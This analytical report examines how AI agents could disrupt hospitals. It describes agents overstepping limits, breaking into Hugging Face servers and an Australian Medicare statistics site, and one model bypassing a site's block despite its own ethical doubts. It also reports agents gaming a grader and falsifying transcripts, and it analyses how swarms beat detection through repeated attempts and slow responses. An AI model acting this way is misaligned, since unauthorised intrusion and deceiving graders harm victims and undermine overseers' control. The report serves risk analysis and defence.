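Other experiments put the agent's own task at risk. Early on 9 July, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash it and was not heard from again. Within about ten minutes, the others were warning everyone not to repeat the test. A crash like this would have ended a lone agent's work, but the group lost only one member and the rest learned from it. Coordinators later sent recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run similar tests. One coordinator authorised a volunteer's test only if the volunteer would accept "permadeath".

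Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice" for the group. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because their tasks were impossible or because they had already seen the flag and believed this disqualified them. One agent with a very large budget left described its prospects as "maybe already near zero" before it agreed to stop. An attacker would not need to persuade its agents, since it could order expendable ones to test a hospital's defences and report what happened.

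The case against coordination is also strong. The agents spent days looking for a general method of passing and never found one. Wijk and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The board spread mistakes, including the belief in a strict grader, as efficiently as discoveries. Agents also announced predictions, based on almost no data, about when their environments would reset, and other agents rearranged their work around those predictions.

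The attack itself gives mixed evidence. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to one instance of its research model, and the agent that found the first credentials also found the first way to read private files. A few agents thus did the hardest parts. One of them then built a tool that let agents send instructions to many compromised servers, so even the spread to 41 servers may have depended less on the number of agents than it seems. But the idea of searching Hugging Face came from another agent, as did other tools used in the attack. Having many agents also let them pursue source code, private data and further credentials at the same time. One persistent agent might have got in eventually, but probably more slowly and without pursuing as many targets at once.

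### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The company chose the dates they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and removed some details from their text to protect its intellectual property. The investigators say that, except where noted, these removals did not matter to their conclusions. They could not question the research model that did most of the attacking because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

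The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, which are logs of an agent's reasoning and actions. By the second visit they had about 285, but these covered only around 30% of the messages about the attack. The final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The agents had tampered with some of these transcripts to fool the grader. The investigators found at least 96 with falsified entries, all of them small and obvious tests.

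The largest weakness is that people read only a tiny part of this material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators relied on AI agents to search and summarise them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the attack was. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

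This affects some findings more than others. Hugging Face's logs confirm the break-in and its scale. The message count comes from a copy of the board, which the agents probably did not alter. The figure of 700 attackers and the explanations of why agents joined come from an AI classifier, so they are less reliable. The judgement that lone agents could not have done as much is an expert opinion about one event, with no comparison group.

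### Teams and single agents in experiments

Controlled experiments can provide the missing comparison. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) summarises two influential 2024 studies by Fang and colleagues. In the first, a single agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when given their public descriptions. The other models, including GPT-3.5 and eight open-source ones, exploited none.

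The second study introduced HPTSA (hierarchical planning and task-specific agents). One agent made a plan and gave each part of it to a subagent that specialised in that kind of attack. The team exploited zero-days that the single-agent systems could not. The study came only about two months after the first, which made teams look like a fast route to stronger attacks.

HPTSA is better evidence for the value of dividing labour than for the value of using many agents. Its subagents had different skills, so it was closer to what Hammond and colleagues call a heterogeneous attack than to a swarm. It also made up for the limits of a 2024 model, which easily lost track of a long task. A separate planner is probably less useful to a model that can work on a task for a day without losing track. The agents in the July incident had similar abilities, so their gains from coordination would have to come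 mostly from sharing information and working in parallel.

More recently, however, Anthropic found that swarms and single agents discover similar numbers of software flaws with the same amount of computation, which means that 100 agents working for an hour would find about as many as one agent working for 100 hours.

Searching for software flaws may be the kind of work that gains least from cooperation, because it splits easily into pieces and a flaw in one program rarely helps anyone find a flaw in another. Shared discoveries should matter more in an intrusion, where a password from one machine can open the next. The July incident suggests that they do, but it is a single case, and its agents had an unusual goal. A fair test would give identical agents the same total computing on a defended network, with a shared channel in some runs and none in others.

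### A hundred attempts

Even agents that share nothing can gain from numbers. Suppose that a single attempt to break into a hospital has a 1% chance of success, and so a 99% chance of failure. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that two both fail is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. The chance that 100 all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

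1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Repetition alone thus makes a poor attacker fairly dangerous, but it also makes it hard to stay hidden. If the hospital has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that it notices none of the 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An attacker who makes all 100 attempts will probably get in but will almost certainly be noticed.

Making fewer attempts lowers both the chance of getting in and the chance of being noticed. With 14 attempts, the attacker has about a 13% chance of getting in and a 49% chance of going unnoticed. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true rates for hospitals, but they show why making many attempts suits an attacker who expects a slow response better than one who needs to stay hidden.

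### Attempts that fail together

Real attempts are not independent. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, and copies attacking the same hospital face the same software and security settings. If the hospital has fixed the flaw the model knows how to exploit, all 100 attempts fail.

This effect can greatly reduce the 63%. Suppose half of all hospitals have a weakness that each attempt has a 2% chance of finding, and the other half have none that these agents can find. A single attempt on a random hospital still has a 1% chance of success, but 100 attempts on that hospital have only a 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100), or about 43%, chance of at least one success. In the extreme case, one hospital in 100 is open to every attempt and the other 99 are open to none, so 100 attempts on a random hospital are no more likely to succeed than one.

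The ExploitGym results show this pattern. If each attempt at the 198 unsolved tasks had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts at each task would have solved about 125 of them. OpenAI's models made many attempts and solved none. Adding agents did not help with those tasks as long as the agents followed the rules, which is partly why they looked for ways to cheat. A hospital cannot count on its attackers getting stuck in the same way, because an attacker who fails at one entry point can try another.

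Alarms can also fail together. The 0.6% figure assumes that the hospital has a separate chance to notice each attempt. If nobody reads the alerts, even a hundred attempts will go unnoticed. On 27 June, a single human judgement let an entire swarm continue.

Sharing makes the agents' successes, as well as their failures, less independent. Once one agent had posted working credentials, hundreds of others could start from inside, so the chance of success was no longer the same for every agent. One discovery can therefore turn a long run of failures into many break-ins within hours.

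### The time between the alarm and the response

An attacker who makes many attempts will probably set off an alarm, so the outcome depends on how quickly the hospital responds. Suppose that, in the example of the 100 attempts, the agents try one after another and the hospital shuts them all out at the first alarm. Each attempt has a 0.95% chance (0.01 × 0.95) of succeeding unnoticed and a 5.95% chance (1 − 0.99 × 0.95) of either succeeding or setting off an alarm. Dividing the first by the second gives the attacker about a 16% chance of getting in before the alarm. If another 50 attempts go through before the hospital responds, the chance rises to about half. If the hospital never responds, the chance is the original 63%.

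Agents that work in parallel can make those 50 attempts in minutes, so a delay that hardly matters against one person may let a swarm succeed. In the July events, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of private information from a Hugging Face server and the first command an agent ran there. A defender who had acted in that time could have kept the agents from running any commands on the servers. After that first command, the agents reached several clusters in less than 13 hours.

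Most of the damage to OpenAI's security in the break-in on 19 July came after its monitoring had raised an alert that day. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account.

When agents share tools, defenders can also disrupt the whole group by cutting off those tools. Hugging Face stopped all the agents at once on 13 July when it revoked its stolen credentials and had their relay shut down. Some agents took the failure for an overloaded service and decided to wait. Cutting off tools works only if the defender also removes the original cause. After OpenAI wiped one message board, agents built a new one two days later.

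Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild machines with some disruption to its users. A hospital has to respond just as quickly but has far more reason to hesitate, because it may lose its phones, pharmacy and imaging at once if it disconnects its network to stop an intruder, as the University of Vermont Medical Center did in 2020.

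## Ways an attack could reach a hospital

The victims of the recorded agent attacks were mostly companies, apart from the medical organisations in Argentina, and the test networks imitated companies too. Agents could plausibly disrupt a hospital in four ways. Criminals could use agents to extort money from one hospital at a time. An attacker could disable a supplier that many hospitals share. A hospital's own AI agents could make damaging mistakes or come under an outsider's control. An AI company's agents could break into a health system while working on an unrelated task.

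Many feasible attacks never happen because nobody wants to carry them out, so an attack can be feasible without being likely.

### Why hospitals are hard to secure

Installing a security fix often means restarting a system. An office can do that overnight, but a hospital ward needs its medication lists at all hours. Errol Weiss is chief security officer of Health-ISAC, whose members share information about threats to healthcare. He warns in the Journal of AHIMA that faster ransomware is especially bad for healthcare organisations because they have little tolerance for downtime. That low tolerance also gives extortionists leverage, since every hour of working on paper adds to the pressure to pay.

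Hospitals that are slow to fix software flaws face more risk as attackers speed up. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between the detection of a flaw and its use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Burke's figures are a politician's summary, and the gap surely varies from flaw to flaw. If a hospital installs fixes once a month, the average flaw stays open for about 15 days, or 360 hours. Waiting added almost no risk when attackers needed years, but if they need 10 hours, the hospital is exposed for 350 of those 360 hours.

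Hospital equipment, such as a scanner, can also keep working long after its maker stops updating its software, and the hospital usually cannot change that software without the maker's approval. Replacing a working machine only for security uses money that could pay for treatment. *Cybercriminals love healthcare*, by Avant, an Australian insurer of doctors, reports that the same competition for funds in medical practices leads to outdated systems, little staff training and gaps in incident planning. Most practices are much smaller than hospitals, but small hospitals have similar problems. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) identifies rural hospitals with tight budgets and overworked staff as potentially the most vulnerable.

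### Criminal extortion of one hospital

Extortion is the pathway that requires the fewest assumptions, because criminals already extort hospitals and already use AI agents against other victims. The likely attacker is a ransomware gang or an affiliate that rents its software. To get in, the attacker needs a stolen password, an unmaintained machine exposed to the internet, or access bought from someone who specializes in obtaining it. Agents could then do much of the work that people now do, such as exploring the network and rewriting commands that fail.

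Weiss describes a more ambitious version, in which one AI program coordinates specialised agents for each stage of the attack and adjusts the plan based on their results. The state-sponsored spies Anthropic caught in 2025 had already built something similar, but a criminal gang using this design to lock a hospital's systems would be new.

No well-documented case combines agents, a hospital and an outage, but any two of the three have occurred together. Agents stole records from medical organisations in Argentina, ransomware without AI shut down systems at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, and JadePuffer's agent destroyed a company's databases. The attack on the British schools is probably the best preview of an attack combining all three, because a person and a model shared the work and the victim was a public service spread over several sites.

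Once criminals get in, they often disrupt care. Weiss cites a 2022 study that found disrupted care in 44.4% of identified ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations. At that rate, if agents let gangs attack 200 organisations a year instead of 100, about 44 more would have their care disrupted, even if each attack were no more effective. The true share is probably lower, because attacks that disrupt nothing are easier to conceal.

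The main technical obstacle is that the hospital may notice the intruder and respond in time. Agents have also not yet shown that they can keep locked data recoverable or collect a ransom, but this limits a gang's income more than it protects patients.

AI agents doing most of the work under a person's direction could already disrupt a poorly defended hospital. Within a few years, they will probably be able to handle nearly all the technical steps of such an attack, leaving people mainly to choose victims and handle payment. Hospitals whose staff monitor alerts around the clock are much harder targets.

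Weiss goes further and says an attack will eventually occur. His certainty deserves slight skepticism because one of the main remedies he recommends is sharing threat information, which is Health-ISAC's business. His claim that the capabilities already exist is consistent with the UK government's tests.

### Disruption through a shared supplier

On 21 February 2024 a ransomware gang called ALPHV BlackCat locked much of the computer system of Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American health company UnitedHealth Group. Change checked patients' insurance, passed on prescriptions, and sent hospitals' claims to insurers, and most of the American health system depended on it. According to the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness*, Change handled 15 billion transactions a year, which touched one in every three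 patient records.

The attackers who breached Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that supplies hospitals, did not need AI. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that they had used stolen login details and that the company had paid a ransom of about $22 million. That payment gives criminals a reason to attack a supplier again.

The gang locked Change's computers, not the hospitals', so wards could still open patients' records. The harm came through payments and paperwork. In March 2024 the AHA surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, and 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in authorising needed treatment. A third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. After Change was working again, 60% needed two weeks to three months to return to normal.

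The AHA had reason to stress the damage, because it represents hospitals and was publicly disputing UnitedHealth's account of how bad the attack was. Payment records provide a check on its claims. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) describes how Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota compared emergency government payments with nearly 4,400 hospitals' revenue from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Among hospitals that received the payments, Medicare revenue fell by an average of 66% in the first six weeks compared with a year earlier.

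Roughly 480 hospitals, or 11%, received emergency payments. Neprash and colleagues found that more than 300 others had comparable or worse losses but received nothing. These hospitals were more likely to be rural and independent, with less money to spare. By a rough count, about 18% of hospitals therefore suffered losses on that scale. This is still severe, but well below the 33% in the AHA's survey. The two figures measure different things, and the AHA counted all revenue. Part of the gap may also be because badly affected hospitals were more likely to respond to the survey.

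A supplier can also disable a hospital's own computers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but by then the affected machines could not start normally, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Hospitals around the world lost computers on their wards, although no intruder had entered their networks.

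An attacker could disrupt hospitals through a software update, but it would be difficult. They would have to get into a software maker's systems, alter an update, and get it past the maker's pre-release checks. According to US prosecutors, Russian military hackers launched NotPetya in 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread far beyond Ukraine and disrupted hospitals in Pennsylvania. Although the hackers were professionals working for a state, they lost control of where their software went.

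The effect on patients depends partly on whether a hospital has an alternative to the service that was attacked. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident* describes a 2024 attack in which intruders took about 6.5 terabytes of data from MediSecure, an electronic prescription company, exposing the details of 12.9 million people. The company entered voluntary administration within three weeks of the government learning of the attack. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that doctors and pharmacists carried on as usual because the country's main prescription service was a separate system. American hospitals had no ready replacement for Change.

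Breaking into a supplier is mostly the same task for agents as breaking into any other company. The closest precedent is the July incident at Hugging Face, which supplies AI models to other companies. The agents there broke in but did not spread to its customers.

Criminals have already disrupted hospitals by attacking a supplier without using AI agents, so this pathway is feasible now. It is less certain that agents could do it with little human help, because a large supplier can usually afford better security than a hospital. A gang might still prefer a supplier, since one break-in affects hundreds of victims and the supplier can pay a larger ransom. Over the next few years, this seems the most plausible way to disrupt hospitals across a region or country at once, because the attacker does not have to break into many separate networks.

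### Hospitals' own AI agents

Hospitals are installing AI agents for tasks such as billing, scheduling and finding records. Bettelheim reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials in which 28% said their organisations already used agents regularly and another 44% said theirs were testing them. More worryingly, 72% of the health leaders surveyed said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without the IT department's formal approval, so some hospitals probably don't know how many agents they have.

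The survey was done for Imprivata, which sells systems for controlling who can log in to hospital computers and so benefits from concern about uncontrolled access. The 72% figure covers other AI tools as well as agents, and some of them may be harmless.

The most discussed danger is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that an agent will read. An agent reads an email much as it reads its owner's instructions and may act on both, whereas a conventional program treats the email as data. The attacker would then not need a password, because the agent already has one. Experts told Bettelheim that an outsider might take over an agent working under a doctor's supervision and use it to look up sensitive information or move between clinical systems. Agents with broad access could also mistakenly remove information, change passwords or alter doctors' orders.

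The recorded incidents are much milder. Bettelheim describes one from 2024 in Ontario, Canada, where an AI note-taking tool joined a meeting of hospital doctors through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Nobody had hijacked the tool, and the hospital's systems kept running. The incident shows poorly controlled access to private information, but it is only a distant precedent for an outage.

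The likely culprit here is a careless hospital or an outsider with modest technical skill. The outsider's main obstacle is that most hospital agents probably still have limited powers. An agent that can only draft a letter can do little harm, even if an attacker controls it. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical and growth officer, wants to keep agents' powers narrow by giving each one credentials that cover one task for a limited time.

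These agents could already leak data or make mistakes, but a hospital-wide outage is unlikely to start with one of them. The risk over the next few years depends mostly on how much access hospitals give them. In the Imprivata survey, 88% of respondents expected agents to work with at least some autonomy on clinical and administrative tasks. If many hospitals buy the same agent, an attacker who learns to control it in one may be able to control it in others, a danger similar to that of a shared supplier.

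A hospital might run a swarm itself, as in the CBS News example, so this pathway would not need one from outside. If one of the hospital's agents accepted a false instruction, the instruction could spread to the others through the channel they use to work together. This is conjecture, and no hospital has reported it.

### Agents acting outside their operator's intent

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up national totals. The site is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was running an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports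 that the model had difficulty finding the figure and took steps that nobody had authorised.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a separate body that publishes health statistics. It then got into the Medicare site between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time.

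The agent ran commands on the site's server, took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and left its own files there. It did not reach patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the site held only totals, with no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

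When OpenAI first reported the breach, in an email on 10 September, it said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, it said the model had retrieved some. The email went to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it until the next day.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the Medicare statistics site |
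| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia and informed Victoria's health department about a separate case |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff found the email |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the flaw was real |
| 18 September | OpenAI informed the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales |
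| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach |
| 24 September | The government announced it, and OpenAI informed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologised |

Services Australia received its first warning 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion either. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks of AI agents after the Hugging Face incident. Apparently nobody in the government knew at the time that an agent had broken into an Australian government site five weeks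 earlier.

The other three agencies were less affected. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that agents used an exposed key at the Victorian health department to download survey totals. At the New South Wales crime bureau, a model used credentials built into a public map to retrieve system settings and logs. Attempts to bypass access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare failed. Marles had said on 24 September that contact with these three sites appeared "entirely normal", which understates what OpenAI disclosed four days later.

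Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles also called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". He was right about the damage, since the site was an old system separate from Medicare itself and investigators found no wider compromise of the network. That separation may have contained the agent, or the agent may have had no reason to go further. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Cyprus Mail that the breach appeared to be significantly more serious than earlier incidents.

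The Medicare site is one of at least two health systems that agents entered this way. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI in October, in which a "highly persistent" internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website. The site blocked the model's first request, and the model found a way around the block. In its written reasoning, the model questioned several times whether this was ethical, but it went ahead anyway. The AI system that graded its work marked some of the resulting answers wrong and others right. If training rewards even some answers obtained this way, models may learn to keep bypassing blocks.

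Most of the recorded activity was much less serious. OpenAI's agents also visited US Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites, but the company found that they only read public information, according to WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI tried a simple hack on a US Department of Education site and failed.

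In both health cases, the agents were looking for statistics and went to government sources. A hospital is a less obvious place to find national figures, but an agent with a question about one hospital might go to that hospital's website. If it broke in, it could accidentally cause damage by writing files or running commands on a live server. Heavy traffic could also cause problems. OpenAI's agents had already crashed the company's own software store through heavy use, and an old hospital system might handle that kind of traffic less well.

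This pathway requires a capable model, internet access and weak containment, all of which existed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and testing and extended its monitoring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and an emerging global challenge. Other companies have had similar incidents, so restrictions at OpenAI alone would not end the problem.

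Escaped agents have already gained unauthorised access to health systems. An accidental outage at a hospital is possible now but unlikely, because an agent would have to reach a critical system and then break it. Stronger models will make entry easier over the next few years. Whether they make accidents more common depends mainly on how well AI companies contain their tests and how many agents outside laboratories can access the open internet.

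### Why medical devices are a different case

The precedents for all four pathways involve records, billing, statistics and ordinary computers. Public fear often centres instead on an attacker changing the dose on a drug pump or the rhythm of a pacemaker. Security researchers have shown since 2008 that this is possible with some devices in a laboratory. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a security update for about 465,000 implanted pacemakers and said it knew of no patients harmed through the flaws the update fixed.

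Attacks have stopped medical devices from working. In 2017, WannaCry affected about 1,200 pieces of diagnostic equipment in England's health service. The review by Straw and colleagues describes attacks that interrupted fetal monitoring and radiotherapy. In such cases the machine becomes unavailable or loses its connection to the records it needs, and staff can see that it has stopped. Tampering is a different kind of harm, because the machine would keep running but do the wrong thing. No criminal attack on a hospital is publicly known to have harmed a patient in that way.

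Criminals have good reasons to attack a hospital's office computers rather than its medical devices. An extortionist makes money by denying a hospital something it urgently needs, and locking the record system does that for every ward at once. Secretly altering a pump brings in no payment. A hospital's office computers are also much like a bank's, so criminals can reuse their tools and experience, while medical devices vary by maker and model and require specialist knowledge. Several of the laboratory demonstrations on devices also required the researcher to be nearby.

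The lack of known tampering cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because tampering would be harder to notice than an outage. Staff might attribute a wrong dose to a fault or a typing error, and few hospitals could investigate the software inside a pump. Attackers who lock records, by contrast, reveal the attack when they demand a ransom. Even so, criminals have had many years and many hospital break-ins to try tampering, and the public record contains many cases of encryption and theft.

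AI agents could reduce the expertise an attacker needs to tamper with medical devices, since they can learn unfamiliar software quickly. The best relevant test is AISI's Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial controls, but it included no medical equipment. Although tampering is possible in principle, there is too little evidence to judge how soon agents could do it in a working hospital. A state or a person set on killing someone might want to tamper with a device, but an extortionist would gain little by it, and an attacker who only wants to stop a hospital from working doesn't need to.

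### The four pathways compared

In the table, "disruption" means an outage that forces staff to change how they care for patients. Theft or exposure of data alone does not count.

| Pathway | Likely actor | Access and capability needed | Nearest precedent | Main obstacle | Feasible now | Within a few years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion of one hospital | Ransomware gang or partner | Stolen or bought access; agents that can explore a network and recover from errors | Hillel Yaffe without AI; the British schools with a person and a model | A hospital that detects and responds quickly | Yes, at poorly defended hospitals, with a person directing | Yes, with people mainly choosing victims and handling payment |
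| Shared supplier | Ransomware gang or state | Entry to a company that many hospitals depend on; for an altered update, control of its release process | Change Healthcare; NotPetya; the July 2024 update, by accident | Better security at large suppliers; substitutes in some markets | Yes for human attackers; uncertain for agents with little help | Probably, and the likeliest route to regional disruption |
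| Hospital's own AI agents | Outsider who misleads an agent, or a careless hospital | Text that the agent reads; an agent with wide permissions | The Ontario meeting summary, a leak with no outage | Limited permissions | Leaks and errors yes; hospital-wide disruption unlikely | Depends on the access that hospitals grant |
| Agents outside their operator's intent | AI company or other operator, by accident | Capable model, internet access and weak containment | The Medicare statistics site, with no outage | No reason to target a hospital; tighter containment | Entry yes; disruption only by bad luck | Entry easier with stronger models; disruption depends on containment |

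## What a computer outage does to patients

Doctors and nurses can work without computers, but they work more slowly and know less about each patient. Most patients only have to wait longer, but some die, and researchers have begun to estimate how many. Nearly all of their evidence comes from ransomware attacks that took place before anyone was known to use AI agents to break into networks. That evidence is still relevant to attacks by agents, because staff who lose access to patient records face the same problems whether a person or an agent locked them.

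### Who gets hurt

Straw and colleagues found that an outage is most dangerous for people who need treatment within minutes or hours, such as those with strokes, cardiac arrests, sepsis or major injuries. One staff member wrote on Reddit that results of troponin blood tests, which help diagnose heart attacks, were arriving four hours late. Patients who depend on digital systems from week to week are also at risk if they can deteriorate quickly. People with diabetes, for example, may lose the readings from their glucose sensors, fall ill at home and arrive as emergencies at a hospital that is still working on paper.

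Cancer treatment relies heavily on computer systems. After one attack, a cancer service's outpatient visits fell by 41%, and visits for chemotherapy infusions fell by 63%. In other attacks, doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Patients receive radiotherapy in many small doses over several weeks, and a gap gives surviving tumour cells time to multiply. Doctors in Ireland later described five patients whose radiotherapy was interrupted during the 2021 attack on the country's health service.

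Some harm appears only later. In New Zealand, the number of patients who had waited four months for elective surgery rose by 25% after an attack. The share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before another attack to 3.1% afterwards. These before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effects of the attacks from those of other changes at the hospitals.

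Hospitals probably under-record the harm, since staff normally report mistakes through the same computers that the attack has disabled. Yearly statistics can also miss it, because they average a short outage over the whole year. Straw and colleagues describe a careful study by Zhao and colleagues, which found no difference in deaths or length of stay between years with and without an attack. But if an outage lasted four weeks and raised deaths by a third during those weeks, the death rate for the whole year would rise by less than 3%.

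### Two outages in 2026

Ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center on 19 February 2026. Its head, LouAnn Woodward, told staff in a memo that day to expect a "multi-day event". She cancelled elective procedures and closed every clinic except one for dialysis (Woodward, 2026). The centre lost its EHR and had only restricted access to phones and email, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

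Emergency and critical care continued. MPB News' *The University of Mississippi Medical Center hit by ransomware attack closes clinics* quotes Woodward as saying that bedside monitors still worked but no longer sent their readings to the EHR, so staff wrote them down. Associated Press' *Mississippi hospital system closes all clinics after ransomware attack* (2026) reports that part of the disruption came from the centre taking its network down as a precaution after the attack. The clinics reopened on 2 March, eleven days after the attack, and ran longer hours to work through the cancelled appointments.

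An attack on the University of New Mexico's health system on 26 October was over much faster. Staff detected the intruder at about 11:30 a.m., and about 40 minutes later managers asked healthcare workers to shut down and unplug their computers, according to Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026). The health system diverted ambulances and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics. Associated Press' *A cybersecurity issue forces a major New Mexico hospital to divert patients* (2026) reports that for several hours the state had no emergency department able to treat the most serious injuries, and two other health systems took extra patients. All the hospitals were open again by that evening, and the clinics resumed the next day. It is unclear whether the attackers locked any data.

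Researchers will probably take months or years to find out whether either outage caused deaths, because they need complete hospital or insurance records. The two outages also differ so much in length that an average over many attacks will describe neither well.

### Deaths across 74 attacks

The best estimate of deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* by the health economists Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026). An earlier manuscript of the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) explains how they built their database of ransomware attacks. They combined a security company's records with the breach reports that American law requires of healthcare organisations, then searched news coverage for signs of disruption. The database covers 374 attacks on healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 74 hit hospitals, affecting 163 in all, or about 4% of those in the United States.

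The economists linked the database to every hospital claim to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals directly. Each claim shows when the patient entered the hospital, what treatment they received and whether they left alive. For each attack, the economists compared the weeks before the hospital discovered it with the weeks after.

Two groups of hospitals that were not under attack served as comparisons, to show what would have happened anyway. The first group was in the same state as the attacked hospitals but in a different hospital region. These hospitals faced the same state rules and were too far away to receive many of the diverted patients. The second group was hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later.

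In their manuscript, Neprash and colleagues report that the number of patients fell by 17 to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Ambulance arrivals fell by 26%, and outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44%. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38%.

### Thirteen or fourteen extra deaths per thousand

The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of people. In the appendix to Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, 3.74% of patients in the comparison with hospitals in the same state died before leaving hospital, or about 37 in every 1,000. The attack added 1.27 percentage points:

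1,000 × 0.0127 ≈ 13 extra deaths

1.27 ÷ 3.74 ≈ 34%

Compared with hospitals attacked later, the attack raised the death rate by 1.40 percentage points from a base of 3.64%, a 38% increase, or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Rounding the base rate to 3 in 100 and the increase to a third understates this as 10 extra deaths per 1,000.

The true figure could be quite different, because the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) runs from about 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000 in the first comparison and from about 5 to 23 in the second.

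The percentage also overstates how much the risk rose for these patients. People in hospital on any given day are sicker than the average admission, because patients with minor illnesses soon go home. Before adjustment for illness, the death rate of those still in hospital was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than that of patients who had already left. Their usual death rate was therefore probably 5 or 6%, and an extra 1.3 or 1.4 points would raise it by roughly a fifth to a quarter. The estimate of 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 does not change.

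Straw and colleagues report that Neprash's team estimated a total of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, about one for each attack on a hospital. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in a hospital is still "a really unlikely event", though more likely during an attack.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths more attacks would cause. The database lists about 12 attacks on hospitals a year. If AI agents doubled that number and the added attacks did as much harm as past ones, about 12 more Medicare patients would die each year, along with an unknown number of other patients. The number of added deaths would be higher if attacks have become more frequent since 2021 or if agents cause longer outages.

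### Why the attacks are the likely cause

Attacked hospitals could simply be worse hospitals. In 2019 their death rate was indeed higher, at 3.1% against 2.7% for the matched hospitals in the same state. Neprash and colleagues deal with this by comparing differences:

effect = (death rate of patients in hospital when the attack began − death rate of patients discharged in the five weeks before), at attacked hospitals, minus the same difference at comparison hospitals

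If attacked hospitals always have more deaths, both rates in the brackets are higher and the excess cancels out. Patients in hospital on a given day are sicker than those who have left, but this is equally true at the comparison hospitals, so it cancels too. The economists would be misled only if the attack coincided with some other change at the same hospital.

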